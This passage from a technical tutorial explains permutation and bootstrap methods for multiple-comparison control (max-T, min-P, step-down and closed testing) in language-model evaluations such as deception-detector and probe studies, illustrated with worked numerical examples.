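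Almost all the shuffled maxima would then come from the small cells. If the cells are independent, the critical difference is about 24 points in every cell. The FWER is still at most 5% when all nulls are true, but the test would almost certainly miss a true difference of 15 points in a large cell, even though that is more than nine standard errors. With standardised statistics, the critical difference falls by about 18 points in the large cells, to 5.6, and rises by about one point in the small cells, to 25.

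The same thing happens when diagnostics use different units. If one diagnostic is a rate between 0 and 1 and another is a score from −10 to 10, the second will determine the raw maximum almost regardless of how informative it is.

Standardising also requires care when a cell is very small. If a classifier gets all 20 items in a cell right, the estimated standard error is zero and the statistic is undefined. The team could use the standard error that applies under the null, or set a minimum for the estimated one. It should choose the rule in advance and apply it in every shuffle.

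Even well-defined standardised statistics can have different null distributions. A t-statistic from ten normally distributed observations exceeds 3.52 in absolute value about 0.65% of the time under the null, compared with 0.04% for a very large sample. In a family that mixes both sizes, the small cells would therefore cause most of the false alarms and raise the critical value for the large cells too.

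The min-P variant keeps small cells from dominating by comparing p-values instead of statistics, since a p-value of 0.001 is equally unusual in every cell. For each shuffle, the team converts every cell's statistic into a p-value using that cell's own null distribution, and records the smallest. A cell's adjusted p-value is then (1 + number of shuffled minima at most as large as its own p-value) / (B + 1). When all cells have the same null distribution, min-P and max-T give the same answer.

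Meinshausen and colleagues point out that min-P needs only one round of shuffling. The team can rank each cell's shuffled statistics against one another, so the same shuffles give both the cell's p-value and the distribution of the smallest p-value. But ranking makes the p-values coarse. With 999 shuffles and the real data, each cell has 1,000 arrangements, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Among 120 independent cells, about 113 of the 1,000 arrangements would contain at least one cell with that p-value. A cell whose real statistic exceeds all of its shuffled ones would therefore have an adjusted p-value of about 0.11, and min-P could not reject any null hypothesis at the 5% level. With 9,999 shuffles, the lowest adjusted p-value would be about 0.012. Max-T avoids this problem because a large enough statistic can exceed all the shuffled maxima, which gives an adjusted p-value of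 0.001 with 999 shuffles.

The manual for *mt.maxT*, an R function for max-T, also covers *mt.minP*, a function for min-P. Both use 10,000 shuffles by default. *mt.minP* also reports a lower version of its adjusted p-values, which counts ties with the observed p-value only once. According to the manual, decisions based on this lower version do not control the FWER.

### Simultaneous intervals

The maximum statistic also yields confidence intervals that hold for the whole table at once. Let θ_j be the true value in cell j, such as the AUROC the detector would have on unlimited data, and let c be the value that the largest standardised error stays at or below with probability 1 − α:

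P( max over j of |estimate_j − θ_j| / SE_j ≤ c ) = 1 − α.

The largest error is at most c only if every error is. The inequality in the brackets therefore means that |estimate_j − θ_j| ≤ c × SE_j in all cells, which is the same as saying that each θ_j lies in the interval

estimate_j ± c × SE_j.

So with probability 1 − α, all 120 intervals contain their true values at the same time. Ordinary 95% intervals don't have this property, because on average six out of 120 would miss their true values.

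Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88. If all the cells are independent, its simultaneous interval runs from 0.66 to 0.94. If the six diagnostics are identical, the simultaneous interval narrows to 0.68 to 0.92. All three intervals exclude 0.5, so the detector carries some signal even after correction for the family. But only the ordinary interval lies entirely above a cutoff of 0.70, and it does not account for the cell having been picked out of 120.

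The critical value for an interval must be based on how estimates vary around their true values. Shuffling the labels shows only how they vary when no detector has any signal. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 has a different standard error, and its errors may be correlated differently with those of other detectors. Dividing by the standard error removes much of the difference in scale but not the difference in correlation, so a critical value from shuffling gives only approximate intervals. One alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the team's own prompts. For each sample, the team calculates how many standard errors each estimate moved from its original value and records the largest movement.

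Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models*, calculate the critical value instead of resampling. They start from the estimates and their covariance matrix, which describes how much each estimate varies and how the estimates vary together. They convert the covariances into correlations, then find the value c for which normally distributed errors with those correlations all stay between −c and c with probability 1 − α. The same calculation gives adjusted p-values. The paper prints the level of its intervals as 1 − 2α, but its critical value gives 1 − α.

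This approach works with any statistical model that gives approximately normal estimates and a reliable covariance matrix, including regressions that account for repeated use of the same prompts. It works less well for a cell where a model refused 1 of 50 requests, because an estimated rate so close to zero is far from normally distributed.

Hothorn and colleagues note that simultaneous intervals are easy to construct from single-step tests because all cells share one critical value. Step-down tests can reject more null hypotheses, but intervals compatible with their results are harder to construct.

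### Origins of the method

The idea began with comparisons of group averages in the 1950s, when John Tukey developed a method for comparing every pair of groups and Charles Dunnett developed one for comparing several groups with a single control. Both use the distribution of the largest standardised difference. For four groups with large samples, Tukey's critical value for the six pairs is 2.57, while Bonferroni's is 2.64. For three groups against a control, Dunnett's is 2.35 and Bonferroni's is 2.39. In their original form, these methods assume independent groups with normal errors and equal variance, so they do not directly fit four models that answer the same prompts.

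Peter Westfall and Stanley Young removed the need to assume normal errors in their 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*, which set out versions of max-T and min-P that use shuffled and resampled data. Economists took up a related idea after Halbert White published *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* in 2000. White's test checks whether the best of many forecasting models beats a benchmark or only looks good because the analyst tried so many. It uses the bootstrap to estimate how large the best model's advantage would be by chance. White did not standardise the differences, so noisy models could dominate the maximum. Peter Hansen proposed a standardised version in 2005.

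Holmes and colleagues introduced the permutation approach to brain imaging in 1996. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explained it to a wider audience with worked examples. They report that it takes more computing time than the standard parametric method but gives similar results when that method's assumptions hold. Hothorn and colleagues later extended the work of Tukey and Dunnett to unequal groups, correlated estimates and many kinds of regression model, and released the method as an R package, multcomp.

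## How to build the null distribution for language-model evaluations

The proof behind the max-T test requires exchangeability, so the team must shuffle something that is interchangeable under the null hypothesis. In a language-model evaluation, candidates include the prompt labels, the model names, and the "before" and "after" labels on scores from an intervention. One way to check a proposed shuffle is to imagine showing a colleague the real table and a shuffled one in random order. If the null hypothesis is true, the colleague should be unable to tell which is real.

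| Question | What the null makes interchangeable | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Does this diagnostic carry signal? | The honest and deceptive labels | Permute the labels among the prompts of a cohort |
| Do these models differ? | The models' results on the same prompt | Swap the model names, separately for each prompt |
| Did the intervention change anything? | The scores before and after, on the same prompt | Flip the sign of each prompt's difference at random |

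### What each shuffle tests

Permuting labels tests whether scores and labels are related, whatever the reason. If the deceptive prompts in a cohort are longer than the honest ones and a detector responds only to length, the test will tend to reject the null hypothesis. That rejection is correct, but it is not evidence that the detector responds to deception. To rule out length as the explanation, the team can permute labels only within groups of prompts of similar length.

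In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) train probes to predict whether a diffusion language model's attempt at a programming problem will pass its tests. These models write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. For the null distribution, the pass and fail labels are shuffled only among attempts at the same problem, so a probe cannot look informative just because it detects which problems are easy.

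To compare models, the team randomly reassigns the four models' results among the four names, independently for each prompt, keeping each model's six diagnostic results together. Every result stays with its original prompt, so the shuffle preserves differences in prompt difficulty. This usually makes it more sensitive than a shuffle that mixes results from different prompts. Shuffling all four names tests the null hypothesis that no model differs from any other. To compare only models A and B, the team should swap only their results, since otherwise the scores of C and D would enter the null distribution.

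Exchangeability is a stronger claim than equal averages, but the two are equivalent when comparing a single pair of models on pass-or-fail scores with independently sampled prompts. In that case, equal accuracy means that "only A passes" and "only B passes" are equally likely, so swapping the models' names doesn't change the joint distribution of their scores. With graded scores, one model could have many small advantages and a few large disadvantages that cancel on average. The swap test can then falsely reject the null of equal averages more than 5% of the time in small samples.

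Swapping two models' results on a prompt reverses the sign of their difference, so the same calculation works for an intervention on one model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses it for most of its measurements. The procedure computes one paired difference per cluster of related items. It then multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random and averages the results, repeating these two steps 10,000 times.

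With few clusters, the team can list every sign assignment instead of sampling. If an intervention changes the scores of five clusters by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, the average change is 5 points. Only two of the 32 assignments, all plus and all minus, give an average at least that far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value possible with five clusters, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level, however large the effect. Reaching that level takes at least six clusters, for which the smallest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. When few assignments exist, the emergent-misalignment study uses the test only to corroborate an effect-size requirement set in advance.

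### One shuffle for all cells

To preserve the dependence between cells, the team draws one random sign per prompt in each shuffle and applies it in all 24 cells of the prompt's cohort (4 models × 6 diagnostics). If a scenario appears in two cohorts, perhaps in two languages, both versions need the same sign.

A shared shuffle also helps when there are few clusters. With six clusters, the smallest possible adjusted p-value for the 24 cells of one cohort is 0.031, so max-T can still reject at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's method would need a p-value of at most 0.05/24 = 0.0021 from the same sign flips, which is impossible with fewer than ten clusters.

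### Moving whole clusters

Safety prompts often come in clusters, such as ten paraphrases of one scenario. If a model misreads the scenario, it may fail all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulates one model's average score on 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions. Depending on how similar the questions in a cluster were, the correct standard error was about 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the one that ignores clustering. By a normal approximation, a nominal 5% test that ignored clustering would have false-positive rates of about 16%, 22% and 35%.

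The shuffle must also preserve the cluster structure. If all the prompts in a cluster have the same label, the team shuffles labels between whole clusters. If a cluster contains both honest and deceptive versions of a scenario, the team shuffles the labels within it. For paired differences, the team draws one random sign per cluster and multiplies every difference in the cluster by it.

Flipping the signs of whole clusters allows prompts within a cluster to be dependent, but it needs enough clusters of reasonable size. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives a condition for regression models in which the number of clusters grows. If cluster c contains n_c of the n items, the sum of (n_c/n)² over all clusters must approach zero, so no cluster may dominate. Twenty equal clusters give a sum of 0.05. If one of the twenty contains half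 the items, the sum is about 0.26, and the outcome depends heavily on that cluster's sign.

The right cluster size can be unclear, because prompts may share a template and templates may share a topic. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) offers a test of whether the smaller grouping, here the template, is enough. The test would compute a score for each template and use only its sign. If scores are correlated within a topic, templates on the same topic will have the same sign more often than random sign flips produce. Templates with very different variances do not distort the test, because it ignores the sizes of the scores. But with only a few topics, it could easily miss a correlation, so a non-significant result is weak grounds for clustering by template.

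Results can also cluster in two directions, for example by prompt template and by model family. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops tests for such data and reports that its main procedure can be conservative when few rearrangements are available. A variant built on pairwise comparisons is guaranteed to keep the error rate at or below α only if the team rejects at p ≤ α/2, and the proof assumes equal numbers of clusters in the two directions. In simulations, rejecting at p ≤ α also controlled the error rate well.

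### How the choice of unit can decide the result

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a game in which a language agent either keeps a reward or gives up reward to reveal a hidden danger in another agent's task. One analysis uses 39 blocks of results, one for each of 13 models in each of 3 replicates of the experiment. The p-value is below 0.0001 when each block's sign is flipped independently, but 0.25 for the same statistic and data when all the models in a replicate are flipped together.

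With three replicates there are only 2³ = 8 sign assignments. The statistic squares the measured effects, so reversing all the signs leaves it unchanged, and the eight assignments give at most four different values. The real data and their sign-reversed copy always count as at least as large as the observed value, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/8 = 0.25. Malenfant's result is this minimum, because the real data gave the largest value available. Even a very strong effect could not have produced a smaller p-value, so 0.25 is not evidence that there is no effect.

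The appropriate p-value depends on whether the models in a replicate faced the same game episodes. If they did, an unusual set of episodes could push all their results in the same direction, and independent flips would count that one chance effect 13 times. If every block used separately drawn episodes, flipping whole replicates would discard real information. A team can check which case applies from its own records before it sees any results. If replicates are the right unit, adding models will not lower the minimum possible p-value, but running six replicates instead of three would lower it to 0.031.

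Malenfant also flips signs by model in another analysis, which suits testing whether an effect extends to other models. Automatic prompt optimisation raised the agents' success as a team by an average of 18.3 percentage points across 13 models (p = 0.002, or 0.049 after Holm's correction). Thirteen models allow 8,192 sign assignments, so the minimum p-value is no longer an obstacle. However, the test is weakened because several of the models come from the same family and may not be independent.

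The way evaluation code assigns random seeds can change the appropriate unit. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer a benchmark many times and tested whether some questions tended to be right or wrong together in the same pass. Ali found no such pattern in twelve runs where every answer had its own seed. In a run where all the questions in a pass shared a seed, the same random numbers pushed many answers toward the same letter. The share of each letter varied between passes 11.8 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.03 times with separate seeds.

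When the questions in a pass share a seed, they are not independent draws, so the pass is the safer unit. The team might not notice the problem from overall accuracy, because the shared seed favoured one answer letter, and the extra correct answers on questions with that answer roughly cancelled the losses on the others. Giving every answer its own seed avoids the problem and keeps the question as the unit.

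### Repeating the fitting and selection

Teams often train a detector or choose its best layer before they compute the final score. If they don't repeat those steps for each shuffle, the null distribution is for a different analysis from the one they ran.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, train probes to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. They test every second layer of four models and report the best, choosing it on the same 200 held-out statements they use to score it. As a check, they train probes on shuffled labels, whose AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers.

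The average of 0.488 is close to chance, as it should be, but a best layer should be compared with the highest AUROC from each shuffle. This requires retraining the probes at every layer in each shuffle. At chance, an AUROC from 100 correct and 100 incorrect statements has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 16 independent, useless probes would score about 0.57 on average and would exceed 0.61 in 5% of cases. Layer selection could therefore explain a score of 0.60, even though 0.60 is far above 0.488. It is very unlikely to explain the finding, because the probes trained on real labels reached between 0.73 and 0.80 at their best layers.

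Selection probably does affect one p-value in Malenfant's study. The study compares the original version of each of 11 models with versions given supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. None of the three training methods changes team success significantly (p = 0.258, 0.812 and 0.254, respectively). When Malenfant takes the best of the three for each model, the average gain is 10.3 points and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.012.

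Sign flipping assumes that gains and losses are equally likely under the null, but the best of three noisy results usually beats a single one. If training had no effect and there were no ties, the best of the three trained versions would beat the original in 75% of models, and it did so in 8 of 11, or 73%. The p-value of 0.012 therefore overstates the evidence, although two of the gains, of 64 and 38 points, are too large to dismiss as noise, and Malenfant calls the best-of-three comparison descriptive. A suitable test would randomly shuffle the "original" and "trained" labels among each model's four versions, then choose the best of the three labelled "trained" again.

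In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues repeat the selection when they build the null distribution. They score a pair of models by the highest similarity between the internal representations in any layer of one and any layer of the other, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while two with 24 and 48 give 1,152. In each shuffle, they scramble which sample in one model corresponds to which in the other, apply the same scrambling to every layer, and take the maximum over layer pairs again.

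This is a max-T test in which the layer pairs are the cells. The correction can change the results a great deal. In an earlier study described by You and colleagues, several measures of overall similarity seemed to increase with model size, but most of this trend disappeared after the same calibration. The trend remained for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours.

In their comparison of probes with the model's own confidence, Miglani and colleagues repeat one of the two steps. They choose the best layer again in each of 200 shuffles but keep the scores from probes trained on the real labels. Keeping the scores would be fine if the probes had been trained on separate problems, because the test labels would not have influenced them. But the team uses cross-validation, in which every problem takes a turn in the test set and helps train the probes for the other turns. The scores therefore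 depend on the same labels that are being shuffled, and the null distribution may be too narrow. In their final-layer analyses, they also chose the best layer before shuffling.

They disclose these limits and make no claims of significance from the analysis. Their remedy is to retrain the probes in every shuffle. This is usually practical for a linear probe, but may not be for a detector that takes days to fine-tune. A team with such a detector can instead train it on one set of prompts and shuffle only the labels of another set.

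### When no exact shuffle exists

For some questions, no relabelling reproduces the null. Shuffling labels removes all signal, so it cannot test whether an AUROC exceeds 0.70. The same problem arises when testing whether an intervention has the same average effect in two cohorts. Scores from before and after the intervention are not interchangeable even if the average effects are equal. Permuting prompts between the cohorts would test whether the effects have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than equal averages.

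In such cases, the team can use the bootstrap described earlier. As with shuffles, each draw must apply to all cells at once and take whole clusters. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, resample medical facts, so the correct and incorrect statements about a fact always enter or leave the sample together.

If the bootstrap draws a cluster twice, that cluster must count twice. Miglani and colleagues report that their code merged repeated problems. A bootstrap draw from a sample of 19 problems contains about 12 distinct ones on average. Counting each of these only once would make the interval for a simple average over problems about a quarter too narrow.

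The multiplier bootstrap keeps the original sample and gives each cluster a random weight instead. Let x_ij be the average score of cluster i in cell j, x̄_j the mean over the n_j clusters in that cell, and w_i a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a draw from the standard normal distribution. In each round, the team draws one weight per cluster, uses it in every cell, and records

max over j of | Σ_i w_i (x_ij − x̄_j) | / (n_j × SE_j).

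The team sets the critical value from these maxima in the same way as from shuffled ones, without rerunning the models or recomputing the diagnostics. For an AUROC, which is not a simple average, the team replaces x_ij − x̄_j with an estimate of how much cluster i shifts the AUROC. Victor Chernozhukov, Denis Chetverikov and Kengo Kato proved in 2013 that the method can approximate the distribution of the maximum even when there are more cells than observations.

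With weights of +1 and −1, the multiplier bootstrap looks almost the same as flipping signs, except that it first subtracts each cell's mean. A sign-flip test assumes the true difference is zero, while the bootstrap describes the errors around the true value, whatever it is. The bootstrap is therefore suitable for intervals and for nulls other than zero, but it has no exact guarantee and relies on having many clusters.

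Bootstrapping also doesn't solve the problem of having only three replicates. Malenfant uses a bootstrap to test whether optimised prompts help one model, Qwen3-4B, more in the original game than in a version without a telltale pattern in the hidden dangers. The bootstrap resamples three optimised prompts and the game episodes within them. The three prompts gave differences of −5.5, +32.0 and +2.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from −7.0 to 31.0. About one resample in nine contains the same prompt three times. The bootstrap has no visible floor like the sign-flip test's minimum p-value of 0.25, so a reader could miss how little three prompts reveal about variation between prompts.

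### A random-effects model for shared items

When all the models answer the same clustered questions, a regression can represent the shared difficulty directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* writes the score of model m on question i in cluster c as

score = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_ic + ε_icm.

Here μ is the overall average and α_m is the model's advantage, which the team wants to estimate. The cluster effect u_c and the question effect δ_ic are random effects, so the regression treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how much they vary. The last term is the remaining noise. The team can use the regression's estimates and their covariance matrix to calculate a max-T critical value by the method of Hothorn and colleagues.

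The regression needs random effects for both subject and question. The paper tests six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With only a subject effect, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, about as large as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Adding a question effect reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 of a direct paired test. After Bonferroni correction, three of the 15 differences were significant in the paired tests but only two in the regression, because the slightly larger standard error raised the third p-value to 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

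This regression gives every model the same subject effects, so they cancel when models are compared. It has no term for a model being unusually good at law or chemistry. If such strengths exist and the team wants conclusions about subjects beyond these 14, the standard errors are too small. Flipping the signs of whole subjects would account for these strengths, and with 14 subjects the minimum p-value is 0.00012, low enough to stay significant after correction for 15 comparisons. The regression can also fail on pass-or-fail data. In an early version of the paper's simulation with weak clustering, the software estimated both random effects as zero and so missed the clustering.

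### Simulating the null from a fitted model

Sometimes the null includes real differences that a shuffle would destroy. In a second part of the study, Ali asks whether 24 models fail the same questions more often than their general skill would explain. Shuffling answers among the models would also remove their differences in skill, so it would test the obviously false null that all the models are equally skilled. Ali instead fits a statistical model in which each language model has one skill level and each question has a difficulty, then compares the real data with datasets simulated from it.

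The comparison uses the second to fourth eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between questions, which measure patterns beyond general skill. Because these eigenvalues have different scales, Ali converts each to a percentile among the simulations and takes the largest, much as min-P takes the smallest p-value. Ali then gets the p-value by comparing this maximum with the same maximum computed in each of 2,000 simulated datasets.

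A rejection shows only that the fitted model leaves something out. With the answer options in their original order, the test gave p = 0.002 against three versions of the one-skill model that allow for guessing. One of the smallest language models, Llama-3.2-1B, had answered "A" 81% of the time. The p-value rose to 0.079 against a version in which a preference for certain letters affects every answer. Someone who had tried only the first three versions might have concluded that the language models share gaps in their knowledge.

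Ali then counted a question as correct only if the language model got it right with the options in each of four different orders, which removes most of the benefit of favouring a letter. The test still rejected two one-skill statistical models. The first lets questions differ in how well they separate strong from weak language models (p = 0.026), and the second, the Rasch model, assumes that all questions do so equally well (p = 0.041).

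A simulated null treats a fitted model as true, so the test's error rate needs checking. Ali generated 300 datasets from each of the two fitted models, where the null is true by construction, and ran the whole analysis on each dataset. At the 5% level, the test against the more flexible model rejected 6.7% of the datasets from that model (95% interval 4.1% to 10.1%) and 8.7% of those from the Rasch model (5.7% to 12.4%). The second rate exceeds Ali's preset limit of 7.5%. Ali then recalibrated the p-values for the real data against these datasets. They range from 0.017 to 0.057, so Ali calls the remaining pattern marginal.

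## Step-down tests and the conditions for naming the cells that differ

A test that is valid when every null is true can show that at least one cell in the table differs. Evaluators usually want to say which cell differs, and that requires strong control.

Weak control is enough for some claims. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* accepts weak control when an analyst tries several analyses of one research question and reports the best. Similarly, a team that searches 30 layers can use a test with weak control to claim that at least one layer carries a signal, but naming the layer requires strong control.

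Romano and Wolf, in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2005), construct an example with two cells in which an effect in cell 2 makes the statistic in cell 1 far more variable. When neither cell has an effect, a one-sided critical value of 1.95 keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. When cell 2 has an effect of about 0.98, the statistic in cell 1 can exceed 1.95 almost half the time, even though cell 1 has no effect. The example is artificial, but comparisons between models can produce a milder version of this problem.

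### Closed testing

Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and Ruben Gabriel introduced closed testing in 1976. It uses tests of whether any cell in a group differs to identify the individual cells that do. The team tests every combination of cells, and the null for each combination is that none of its cells has an effect. The team rejects a single cell's null only if it rejects the null for every combination that contains that cell.

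Suppose three cells have uncorrected p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The team tests each combination of cells with Bonferroni's method, multiplying the smallest p-value in the combination by the number of cells in it.

| Cells in the combination | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 |

A cell's adjusted p-value is the largest value among the rows that include it. The adjusted p-values for cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, so the team can name cells 1 and 2. Bonferroni's method alone would give cell 2 an adjusted p-value of 0.06. With Bonferroni tests for the combinations, closed testing gives the same results as Holm's method.

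The procedure has strong control because the team tests every combination, including the one that contains exactly the cells whose nulls are true. A false rejection of any cell requires the team to reject that combination too, and a valid 5% test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The team doesn't need to know which combination it is.

The team can use any valid test for the combinations, but the choice affects which cells it can name. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so several moderate results can be significant together. Three independent cells with p-values of 0.06 give a combined p-value of about 0.01. The team could then claim an effect somewhere among the three, but it could not name a cell, since none is significant even without correction. Fisher's test also requires independent p-values, and p-values from diagnostics computed on the same outputs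 are rarely independent.

Closed testing is simplest for pairwise comparisons of three models. If any two of the pairwise nulls are true, all three models are equal, so the only combined null to test is that all three are equal. *Pairwise comparisons of three groups* (2021) recommends the resulting procedure. The analyst computes one global p-value and three uncorrected pairwise p-values, then raises any pairwise value below the global one to match it. With a global p-value of 0.03 and pairwise values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.60, the adjusted values are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60.

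This shortcut fails with four models, for the same reason as the two-stage procedure described earlier. If one model is very different and the other three are equal, at least one of the three comparisons between equal models gives a false positive about 12% of the time, assuming independent groups and normal errors.

### The step-down algorithm

Closed testing of 120 cells would take 2^120 − 1 tests, more than 10^36. Westfall, Zaykin and Young (2002) explain in *Multiple Tests for Genetic Effects in Association Studies* that 120 tests are enough if the analyst tests each combination by its smallest p-value. The same shortcut works with the maximum statistic, as long as no combination has a lower critical value than a smaller combination inside it.

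To see why, take the cell with the largest statistic in the table. It supplies the maximum in every combination that contains it, so a statistic that exceeds the critical value for all 120 cells also exceeds the critical value for each smaller combination. For the second cell, the team has already rejected every combination that includes the first, so it needs to test only the 119 cells that remain. Continuing in this way gives the step-down version of max-T:

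1. Order the cells from the largest absolute statistic to the smallest.
2. Compare the first cell with the shuffled maxima over all cells, as in the single-step test.
3. If the team rejects that cell's null, drop the cell and find the largest absolute statistic among the remaining cells in each of the same shuffles.
4. Give the next cell the p-value (1 + number of new maxima at least as large as its statistic) / (B + 1).
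5. If this p-value is lower than the previous cell's adjusted p-value, raise it to match.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until an adjusted p-value exceeds α, and reject no further cells.

To report adjusted p-values for the whole table, the team continues the calculation past the stopping point. The adjusted values never decrease from one step to the next, so this adds no rejections.

In the earlier example with cells A to D and 999 shuffles, the step-down test gives these results:

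| Cell | Statistic | Cells in the maximum | Maxima at least as large | Step-down p-value | Single-step p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| B | 2.5 | B, C, D | 44 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| C | 2.2 | C, D | 69 | 0.070 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.9 | D | 369 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

The step-down test rejects A and B at the 5% level, while the single-step test rejects only A. In 15 of the 59 shuffles whose maximum reached 2.5, A was the only cell to reach it, so those 15 no longer count against B once the team has rejected A. The result for B is still fragile, because its adjusted p-value of 0.045 has a standard error of about 0.0066 from the random shuffling alone.

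Step 5 changes nothing in this example because the p-values already increase from A to D. It matters when the team drops a cell that produces unusually large chance results. If B's p-value were 0.060 and C's were 0.030, the team would raise C's to 0.060, because it cannot reject C after failing to reject B.

The extra computation is small. *Pathway-based approach using hierarchical components of rare variants to analyze multiple phenotypes* orders the tests from the smallest real statistic to the largest. For each shuffle, it keeps a running maximum in that order, so one pass gives the maximum at every step.

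A step-down adjusted p-value is never higher than the single-step one, and *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* describes step-down min-P as uniformly more powerful than single-step min-P. The gain is small when the team rejects few cells. With 120 independent cells, the critical value falls only from 3.52 to 3.50 after ten rejections, and to about 3.33 after sixty.

Small samples can make the gain over Bonferroni's method much larger, because many tests cannot produce a very small p-value. Westfall and colleagues give an example with five patients, five controls and six genetic tests. One test has an uncorrected p-value of 0.0079, which Bonferroni's method raises to 0.047 but step-down min-P raises only to 0.016. A test can reach 0.0079 only if exactly five of the ten people carry the genetic feature, which is true for only two of the six tests, so step-down min-P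 corrects for two tests instead of six. The same would happen in a safety evaluation with pass-or-fail scores and only a few prompts per cell.

### Why dropping cells keeps the error rate

Romano and Wolf prove that the step-down test has strong control under two conditions. Before the first false rejection, the team has dropped only cells with real effects, so the remaining cells still include all those whose nulls are true. The falsely rejected cell has the largest statistic among the remaining cells, and therefore among the true nulls. If critical values never rise when cells leave the family, this statistic also exceeds the critical value that the team would have used for the true nulls alone.

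The FWER is therefore at most the probability that the largest statistic among the true nulls exceeds the critical value for that set. Controlling the FWER across the whole table then reduces to keeping the error rate of a single test, that of the true nulls, at or below α. The critical values must also be monotone, meaning that dropping cells never raises them. Reusing the same shuffles guarantees this, because removing a cell cannot increase the maximum in any shuffle.

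Strong control still depends on whether the single test has the right error rate when other cells contain real effects. This applies to both the step-down and single-step tests. The single-step test's critical value is at least as high as the one for the true nulls, so it has strong control whenever the step-down test does.

### Subset pivotality

*Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* explains that controlling the FWER exactly would require the distribution of the smallest p-value among the true nulls, but nobody knows which nulls are true. The analyst instead uses the distribution of the smallest p-value among all the tests, calculated as if every null were true. Including the extra tests can only make the correction stricter, but treating real effects as absent could make it stricter or more lenient.

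Treating every null as true does no harm under subset pivotality, the condition that, for any set of cells whose nulls are true, the joint distribution of their statistics is the same whether or not the other nulls are true. Westfall and Young introduced the term in their 1993 book.

The condition normally holds for the deception detectors in the running example. Suppose detector 1 works and the scores of detectors 2 and 3 are unrelated to the labels. Shuffling the labels then leaves the joint distribution of those scores and labels unchanged, however well detector 1 works. Each statistic must also depend only on the labels and its own cell's scores. If the team divided every cell's result by one standard error pooled across the table, a real effect in one cell could change the statistics in all the others.

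Romano and Wolf's proof for comparing two groups on many measurements also assumes that, if the nulls for several measurements are true, those measurements have the same joint distribution in both groups. This assumption could fail here. Detectors 2 and 3 could each have the same distribution of scores on honest and deceptive prompts, yet agree on honest prompts and disagree on deceptive ones. Both nulls would be true, but shuffling would change the joint distribution of the two detectors' scores. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts, the effect on the critical value should be small in large samples, because shuffling then approximately preserves the correlation between the two AUROCs.

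### When the condition fails

Pairwise comparisons of three models can violate subset pivotality. Suppose three models answer 1,000 pass-or-fail prompts and their results agree on 800. On each of the other 200, model 3 passes and exactly one of models 1 and 2 passes, with each equally likely to be the one. Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate, while model 3 passes about 100 more prompts than either. The difference in the number of prompts passed by models 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

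Now suppose the team shuffles all three model names on every prompt and uses the raw difference in passes as its statistic. Each of the 200 prompts has one failure, which the shuffle assigns to a random model. A third of the time it goes to model 3, and models 1 and 2 both pass. The shuffled difference between models 1 and 2 therefore has a standard deviation of only √133, or about 11.5 prompts. The real effect in model 3 makes the null distribution for the difference between models 1 and 2 too narrow.

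The step-down test correctly rejects the two comparisons that involve model 3, then compares only models 1 and 2. In that comparison, a difference of 24 prompts is significant, and two equally accurate models differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. The single-step test requires a difference of about 28 prompts, which gives an error rate of about 6%.

*Comparing three groups* describes unstandardised differences like these as a standard choice for three-group permutation tests. Dividing each difference by a standard error recomputed in every shuffle would remove most of the problem in this example, because the standard error shrinks along with the shuffled differences.

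Romano and Wolf discuss the more direct remedy of shuffling only the models involved in the null being tested. If the team swaps only models 1 and 2, the test is valid and requires a difference of 30 prompts. This is more than the 28 required when all three pairs are in the family, so the critical values are no longer monotone. The team can restore strong control by computing a critical value for every combination of the remaining comparisons and using the highest. This is easy with three models, but Romano and Wolf warn that the computation can become prohibitive as the number of comparisons grows.

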